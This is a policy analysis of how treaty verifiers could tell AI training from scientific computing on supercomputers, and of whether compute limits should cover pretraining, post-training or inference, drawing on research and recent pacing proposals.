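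*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers could identify the type of neural network a job was training from 60 seconds of seven GPU readings. The paper used 3,430 labelled jobs on TX-Gaia, covering 26 types of network. The best classifier was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of a job, but only 82% with the first minute, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. All the labelled jobs were AI, so the result can't show whether a classifier would mistake a simulation for training.

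The widest survey covers Summit, a supercomputer where most jobs had no labels. In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) grouped about 200,000 of the 1.6 million jobs in Summit's 2021 log by how their power per node changed over time. Only 60,000 fell into the 119 usable groups. Most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs were compute-heavy and drew high power. This overlap is unsurprising because the study averaged power over ten seconds, which erases a training rhythm of about one second.

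Karimi and colleagues also found that a classifier becomes less accurate over time. After training on nine months of jobs, theirs put 92% of the following month's jobs in the right group, but only 49% over the following three months. It was much more consistent at detecting jobs that matched no known group, at 82 to 85%. A verifier on a scientific machine should probably let its classifier label jobs "unknown" and retrain it every few weeks.

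A job's script or description can also help identify the type of work. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* predicts whether a job will draw high or low power from the software names in its script, with 89% accuracy over 1.5 million jobs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) uses keywords in job descriptions to sort an academic cluster's jobs into training, batch inference, serving and other work. Both methods suit energy research, where users have no reason to mislabel their jobs.

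All this work assumes that users aren't trying to disguise what they run. Copos and Peisert put evasion outside their scope, and Kimpson notes that power-signature studies of supercomputers generally make the same assumption. It is reasonable for a graduate student running a climate model, but not for the rare user a treaty is meant to catch, and it fails completely if the government that owns the machine is hiding something.

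### Simulations that look like training

Many simulations divide space into blocks and give each GPU one block. At every time step, the GPUs calculate what happens inside their blocks and then swap boundary values with their neighbors. Solvers such as conjugate gradient also add up a few numbers across all the GPUs in each iteration, so none can continue until the slowest has finished. As a result, the job alternates between high-power computing and low-power communication, as pretraining does. A solver exchanges far less data than pretraining, which exchanges a full set of gradients, but a power meter doesn't measure how much data the GPUs exchange.

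Minos gives the clearest evidence that the power use of AI and scientific programs overlaps on recent chips. Jain and colleagues recorded the power of both kinds of program on AMD MI300X GPUs every one or two milliseconds and compared how often each program reached each power level. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Llama model fell into the same broad group as a large run of MILC, a physics code that simulates the forces between quarks. When they added inference on a small Qwen language model, its closest match among all the programs was MILC.

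The same code can also change groups with problem size. A small MILC problem drew little power and spent its time waiting for memory, while a larger one looked like the AI jobs. A verifier who wanted to record every declared program, as Kimpson did for one chip, would therefore have to record each at several problem sizes, on a machine where users keep bringing new code. But Minos, which Jain and colleagues built to manage power, overstates the difficulty for a verifier in one respect, because it ignores the order in which power levels occur. A classifier that tracks changes over time could separate some jobs that Minos groups together.

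The non-AI program that fooled Kimpson and colleagues' site-power classifiers is weaker evidence about real solvers, because they made it by softening the transitions in their own simulated training signal. The test shows that a solver with a power cycle like this would cause false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many real solvers have one. Some codes are too slow for their tracker to detect, such as LSMS, a materials code whose iterations last tens of seconds on the MI300X.

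Measuring closer to the chip should help with these cases, because a solver has no weight update, the part of training that a fast current probe picks up best. There is less reason for confidence in the nine readings that chips report about themselves. Rahman and Tajdari included only 65 scientific runs among their 1,404, with programs such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies, so their 3.06% false-alarm rate may not hold on a machine that runs hundreds of codes. Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which training rarely needs, but none of the nine readings shows the number format.

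### AI built for science, and many small models

Some scientific jobs are AI training. DeePMD, one of the programs in Minos, uses neural networks to speed up simulations of molecules. A definition based on weight changes covers training these networks, and only the FLOP count distinguishes that training from a frontier run. The EU's threshold applies to general-purpose models, so a network that only predicts how atoms move would fall outside it. The draft treaty's definition of a training run has no such restriction. Exempting models by subject would burden scientists less, but someone would then have to check that a "protein model" had not also been trained on ordinary text.

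One project may also mix all three kinds of work. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) describes a workflow for designing proteins that bind to a target. Molecular simulations run on ordinary processors, while GPU nodes train a generative model or use it to propose candidates whenever a batch is ready. The guide advises researchers to submit the phases as separate jobs to avoid wasting GPUs. Separate jobs would also help a verifier, because each entry in the scheduler's log would then describe one kind of work.

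Small AI experiments are harder to judge because each is harmless and a project may run thousands. The cancer project described in *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* used software that automatically generated neural networks and measured the time, energy and speed of each one on Summit. If a search like this trained 10,000 networks with 10¹⁸ FLOP each, it would use 10²² FLOP in total, the level above which the draft treaty requires approval for a single run, but each network would account for only a ten-thousandth of that.

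A project total is therefore a reason to check whether later jobs continue from weights that earlier jobs saved, which would make them one long run. The total alone is not a violation. The MIT logs described by Tang and colleagues record how many megabytes each job reads and writes, which could help find jobs that load a large saved model, though the amount alone wouldn't identify the file.

### A screening procedure

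A verifier can start with evidence that is easy to collect, move to more intrusive evidence, and ask for code only at the end. In a hypothetical example, 150 projects run 20,000 jobs in a month on a university supercomputer with 1,000 H100 chips.

The scheduler's log lists each job's chip-hours, which limit how much computing it could have done. A job under 280 H100-hours can't have exceeded 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the draft treaty's approval level, so the verifier sets it aside for now. The screen has to count both chips and hours, because 1,000 chips can reach 10²² FLOP in three hours. Long jobs do tend to use the most computing. On TX-Gaia, jobs of more than a day account for 70% of GPU-hours, according to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026). In the example, 600 jobs are large enough to keep.

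A classifier then sorts the 600 jobs. If 200 of them are training, then at Rahman and Tajdari's rates it flags 198 of those and about 12 of the other 400. If another 30 simulations always look like training, about 240 jobs remain.

The verifier then adds up the computation used by each project's flagged jobs, counting every small job from the first step at its maximum so that nobody gains by splitting up a run. Summit's log already recorded a project for each job, so this step needs no new data. Inspectors should also compare user names in case one team spreads its work over several projects. Suppose 25 projects exceed 10²² FLOP.

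| Step | Evidence | What remains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Screen by chips and hours | Scheduler log | 600 of 20,000 jobs |
| Classify | Chip readings or a current probe | 240 jobs |
| Add up by project | Project and user names, including small jobs | 25 of 150 projects |
| Inspect | Code, settings and saved weights | Projects that trained one large model |

Only those 25 projects have to explain their computing. Many could list the models they trained and the FLOP used for each. If a list looked doubtful, the verifier would read code or rerun a few training steps. The verifier should also request code for a few randomly chosen large jobs that the classifier cleared, because well-disguised training would otherwise not count toward its project's total.

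A computing center that is independent of its users could do most of this itself and pass on only the results.

### Classified government work

The El Capitan supercomputer exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Copos and Peisert note that closed sites usually restrict access to heavily vetted employees. That vetting protects a government from its own staff, so it doesn't address the concerns of a foreign verifier who is worried about the government itself.

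Secrecy weakens the procedure from the first step. The size and timing of jobs may reveal the pace of a weapons program, so a government might disclose only how many chips it has. The verifier could then calculate the most computing the whole machine could do, but a machine with 40,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 hours.

Classified computing is an even harder case. Research on power signatures shows that a sensor can identify which program is running, and a weapons laboratory has to keep that secret. Both sides could examine a sealed computer that reads the signal and reports only "training" or "not training". But a weapons simulation that resembles training would keep raising false alarms, and the two sides could not resolve them by inspecting the classified code.

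Computing use could be totaled by project with numbers in place of project names. But the government would assign the numbers and could give a new one to each piece of a long run. The last step would be impossible unless a government let foreign inspectors read its weapons codes, which is hard to imagine.

Human sources, such as staff who report violations, may be the only remaining way to check a large classified machine that is exempt from inspection. An agreement can instead limit how much AI hardware is exempt. At 40% of full speed, about 80 H100 chips would take a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 8,000 would reach 10²⁶ in the same time. A limit of 8,000 chips leaves room for a serious classified program. If the limit were only 80, a government would have to move most of its secret simulations to processors that are poor at training, or accept inspectors at machines it has never opened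 to a rival.

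## Choosing whether a limit covers pretraining, all training or inference as well

A cap on the number of exempt chips, like the one suggested for classified machines, limits everything those chips can do, including inference. Most proposals are meant to be narrower, on the assumption that training creates dangerous capabilities and running a finished model only uses them. But developers also raise capability after pretraining and while a model is answering, so drafters have to decide which of these stages to limit. A wider limit closes loopholes but restricts more people, and it can change what the verifier has to measure.

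### The case for limiting only pretraining

Early verification proposals aimed to detect single large training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training, such as a run above a FLOP threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main argument for such thresholds the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They considered training compute the best available metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They also called it an imperfect proxy, and recommended that crossing a threshold trigger notification and testing, with regulators choosing safeguards based on the test results. A treaty that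 bans every run above a threshold relies on training compute much more heavily than they recommended.

Pretraining is also the easiest stage to police. It occupies many chips for weeks, makes a site's power use rise and fall, and needs fast links between chips, which inspectors can slow down. If a limit covered only pretraining, ordinary users would lose little at first, since existing models would keep running and businesses could still fine-tune them. Users would miss out on larger models that nobody had trained yet.

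OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the best recent argument that pretraining matters most. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. He measures that ability by log-perplexity, the average surprise per token on text the model has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

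where *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At 0.7, the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out part of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is good evidence that pretraining still drives progress, at least at OpenAI and on code. It is weaker evidence for a FLOP limit, because the loss doesn't show how much of the improvement came from extra computing and how much from better data or algorithms.

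Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. A verifier could check a declared model by measuring its perplexity on secret test text, without classifying any chip's work. Developers can also track perplexity during a run and stop in time, which is harder with tests of a finished model's abilities.

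Surprise per token is hard to compare across companies, however. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its surprise per token. If a word has a total surprise of 1.2, its surprise per token is 1.2 as one token but 0.6 as two. Dividing by characters instead would remove most of this difference.

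Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave almost no probability to tokens containing a Z, its perplexity on normal text would be very high. They would accept a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of rules, but consider it weaker than the alternatives, partly because it doesn't cover progress made outside pretraining.

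### Counting every change to the weights

Models can improve a lot after pretraining. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that reinforcement learning alone raised its pretrained model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking a majority vote over many attempts raised the score to 86.7%. A limit on pretraining alone would cover neither gain. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training used only around a fifth of the computing behind the closely related DeepSeek-R1, so a modest amount of computing produced most of the improvement on this test.

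Contest mathematics probably overstates the general effect, because reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answers. The model also learned to write much longer solutions, so part of the apparent gain from training comes from longer reasoning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts only pretraining compute.

European and Californian law already count training after pretraining, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits it separately. If a limit covers this training, a verifier would also have to detect reinforcement learning, which none of the main detection experiments included.

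Few ordinary users would notice a limit on post-training today, but that could change if products start learning from each customer. A service that trained a 70-billion-weight model every day on 1,000 tokens from each of a billion users would use 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP a day, at six FLOP per weight per token. It would reach a cumulative limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within three days, while a service with a million users could continue for more than six years. The limit would fall hardest on the most widely used products, even if each day's learning added very little capability.

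### How far longer reasoning can replace a larger run

Neither scope covers the computing a finished model uses to answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the effect of scaling up inference depends on where it happens. If customers use the extra inference, a model trained below a threshold can perform like one trained above it whenever somebody pays for longer reasoning. Ord expected this to derail governance by training compute, because the threshold would no longer separate weak systems from strong ones. He also saw benefits. Releasing or stealing a model's weights would matter less, because using them well would take so much computing, and the first human-level systems would have less effect if they were expensive to run.

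Extra inference inside a laboratory has less predictable effects. It might simply revive pretraining by supplying better data. Or a developer could use it for a form of self-improvement, letting a model reason at length, training it to give the same answers quickly, and repeating the cycle with the improved model, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

The 2026 pretraining data weakens one premise, that developers were moving from larger pretraining runs to more inference. Ord had already softened part of the argument. In the February 2025 version, he expected growth in customers' inference to make open-weight models less important. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the October version, says it would make them "somewhat" less important. Another reply is that the problem is less serious for thresholds of the kind Heim and Koessler defended. If crossing a threshold only leads to testing, regulators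 can test the model with a large reasoning budget before deciding anything. A treaty that bans runs above a threshold has no such second step for the models below it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In December 2024, the ARC Prize organization reported that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of abstract puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing, which cut its errors by about half.

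Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can replace about 100 times more training. An ordinary 500-token answer from a 70-billion-weight model takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, so an answer with 1,000 times more computing takes 7 × 10¹⁶. The alternative is to train the model with 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁴. By this rough comparison, longer reasoning reaches the same capability with less total computing until the operator has generated about 1.4 billion answers, or 14 billion if a factor of 100 is enough.

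A popular service would pass 1.4 billion answers in days, so training is the better investment for it. A government that wants a million excellent answers about weapons design is in a very different position. Those answers would take 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the extra training. A thousand H100 chips running at 3% of full speed, as text generation often does, would finish in about four weeks. Longer reasoning thus undermines a training limit most when a few people use a model for something important, which is also the case a security agreement worries about most. (Some tasks don't improve with longer reasoning at all, and the estimate says nothing about those.)

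Allowing unlimited inference also affects ordinary users. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said he thinks rich people can now buy better AI than everyone else, because companies have begun to sell higher tiers at ten times the price. He expects more inequality as inference grows. An agreement that freezes training but leaves inference unrestricted would probably make this inequality grow faster, because selling longer reasoning would be one of the main ways companies could still offer a better product.

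### Bringing inference under the limit

The simplest way to close the gap is to limit total computing. A verifier could then count chips and hours, or meter energy, without determining what the chips were doing. The limit would also cover synthetic data generation, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and very long answers.

A total limit that includes inference is hard to set because serving customers takes so much computing. If a billion people each received ten ordinary answers a day from the 70-billion-weight model, the service would use 7 × 10²³ FLOP daily, or about 2.6 × 10²⁶ a year. It would exceed a total limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on the second day. A limit high enough to allow the service would also let an operator shut it down for five months and train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP instead. A cap on computing per answer would avoid this problem, but it would restrict customers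 who want an AI program to work on a long task for hours, and only the operator's records would show where one answer ended and the next began.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, propose limiting computing by its purpose. Companies would report how they use their chips, independent auditors would check the reports, and a cap would apply to the share used to improve capabilities, whether through training or inference. Computing used to serve customers would not be capped, but conversations with customers would count toward the cap if the company later trained on them.

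In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities work takes 66% of a company's computing, including two percentage points of customer inference that the company later trains on. Under the cap, capabilities work falls to 20%, and the share that only serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Users would get far more access to existing models but wait longer for better ones. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research by AI systems speeds itself up, by about a year.

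An auditor would have to separate computing for research from computing for customers, instead of training from inference. Sensors can't do this, because a chip draws the same current whether it writes code for a company's researcher or for a customer. The proposal relies on a log that records the user, model, data and chip-hours behind every job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in a fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, believe that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reports using 15% for research might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

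A limit on capabilities work also needs a definition of that work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. But they exempt some safety research and product work so that companies can still use their remaining chips, and they recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. Auditors can ignore disputes about small jobs, which hardly affect the total.

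### Rules without a compute threshold

A fixed FLOP limit also becomes less restrictive as research makes each operation more productive. In a study of split training, Rahman assumed that software efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under the draft treaty. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would accomplish as much after five years as 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP does now, and AI systems that do research could make this happen sooner. This is the best reason to regulate developers, capabilities or AI-driven research directly. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. The proposals of late 2026 have at least made the options more concrete.

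A bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue, according to Roll Call (2026). Regulators could check revenue in company accounts, and small firms and universities would avoid the paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a government laboratory has none and a new company can spend billions from investors before it sells anything.

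Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower capability gains. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a pause and outlines a law that would combine risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block frontier training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

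Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Two analyses estimated what such waits would achieve.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
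| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |

The first two rows come from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the others from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The last row suggests that postponing one large run achieves little while other research goes on, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates that delay. The two analyses are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The group also prefers caps on research computing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about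 equal to waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

To enforce a wait that starts when training ends, a verifier needs to know the end date and which model the company's researchers used each day afterward. Neither is obvious from outside. Reinforcement learning can continue indefinitely, so a company could dispute the end date, and researchers could use an intermediate version before training ended. Rerunning a sample of declared inference would work better than a power sensor, because it checks which model produced the answers. But it would not show who asked the questions, and a researcher might use the new model through a customer account if the company had already released it.

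The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A verifier would compare test results over time. The results would mean little unless the rule also fixed how much computing the model may use on each question, since o3 scored 75.7% or 87.5% depending on that amount.

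The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would define prohibited systems by their abilities. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, names no compute figure. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could "easily be modified" to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The phrase about modification seems to extend the ban to fine-tuning and perhaps longer reasoning. Ordinary users would keep today's models only if regulators judged that none of them already met the definition, which would be hard to decide now that AI outperforms people at many tasks.

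The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place. A verifier would have to detect training to enforce that pause, unless the agency defined development by something other than training.

| Proposal | Must a verifier tell training from inference? | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's common limits | Only to find undeclared models | A model's predictions on fixed text |
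| Larsen and Dean's compute cap | No, but it must tell research from customer service | Chip-hours by user and purpose |
| Amodei's waiting period | Yes, to date the end of training | Which model researchers use, and when |
| SAFE AI Act's growth limits | No, for declared models | Test scores at a fixed reasoning budget |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably, for the pause | Abilities, including after easy modification |
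| House draft on large developers | No, to decide who is covered | Revenue |

A verifier still has to track compute even if the limit drops its compute threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research, even a rule that only delays internal use of a new model, needs audited accounts of how companies use their chips. Otherwise a company can do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Capability tests have the same problem, because a verifier can only test models it knows about.

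These proposals are written mainly for American companies, whose government can demand logs, question staff and place evaluators in their offices. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think domestic rules would also slow China somewhat, because its companies would have weaker American models to distill and weaker algorithms to steal. But Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement.

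A rival state is unlikely to give foreign inspectors the access that Amodei's evaluators would have. Without it, a verifier can't tell research from customer service, or know which model an employee used on a given day. Weight changes at least leave physical traces, so a limit on all training is the most practical choice between rivals. That limit has to be low enough to allow for the capability that longer reasoning can add. If negotiators want to keep every system less capable than a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and inference can replace a hundredfold increase in training, they would have to set the limit at about 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues put it.
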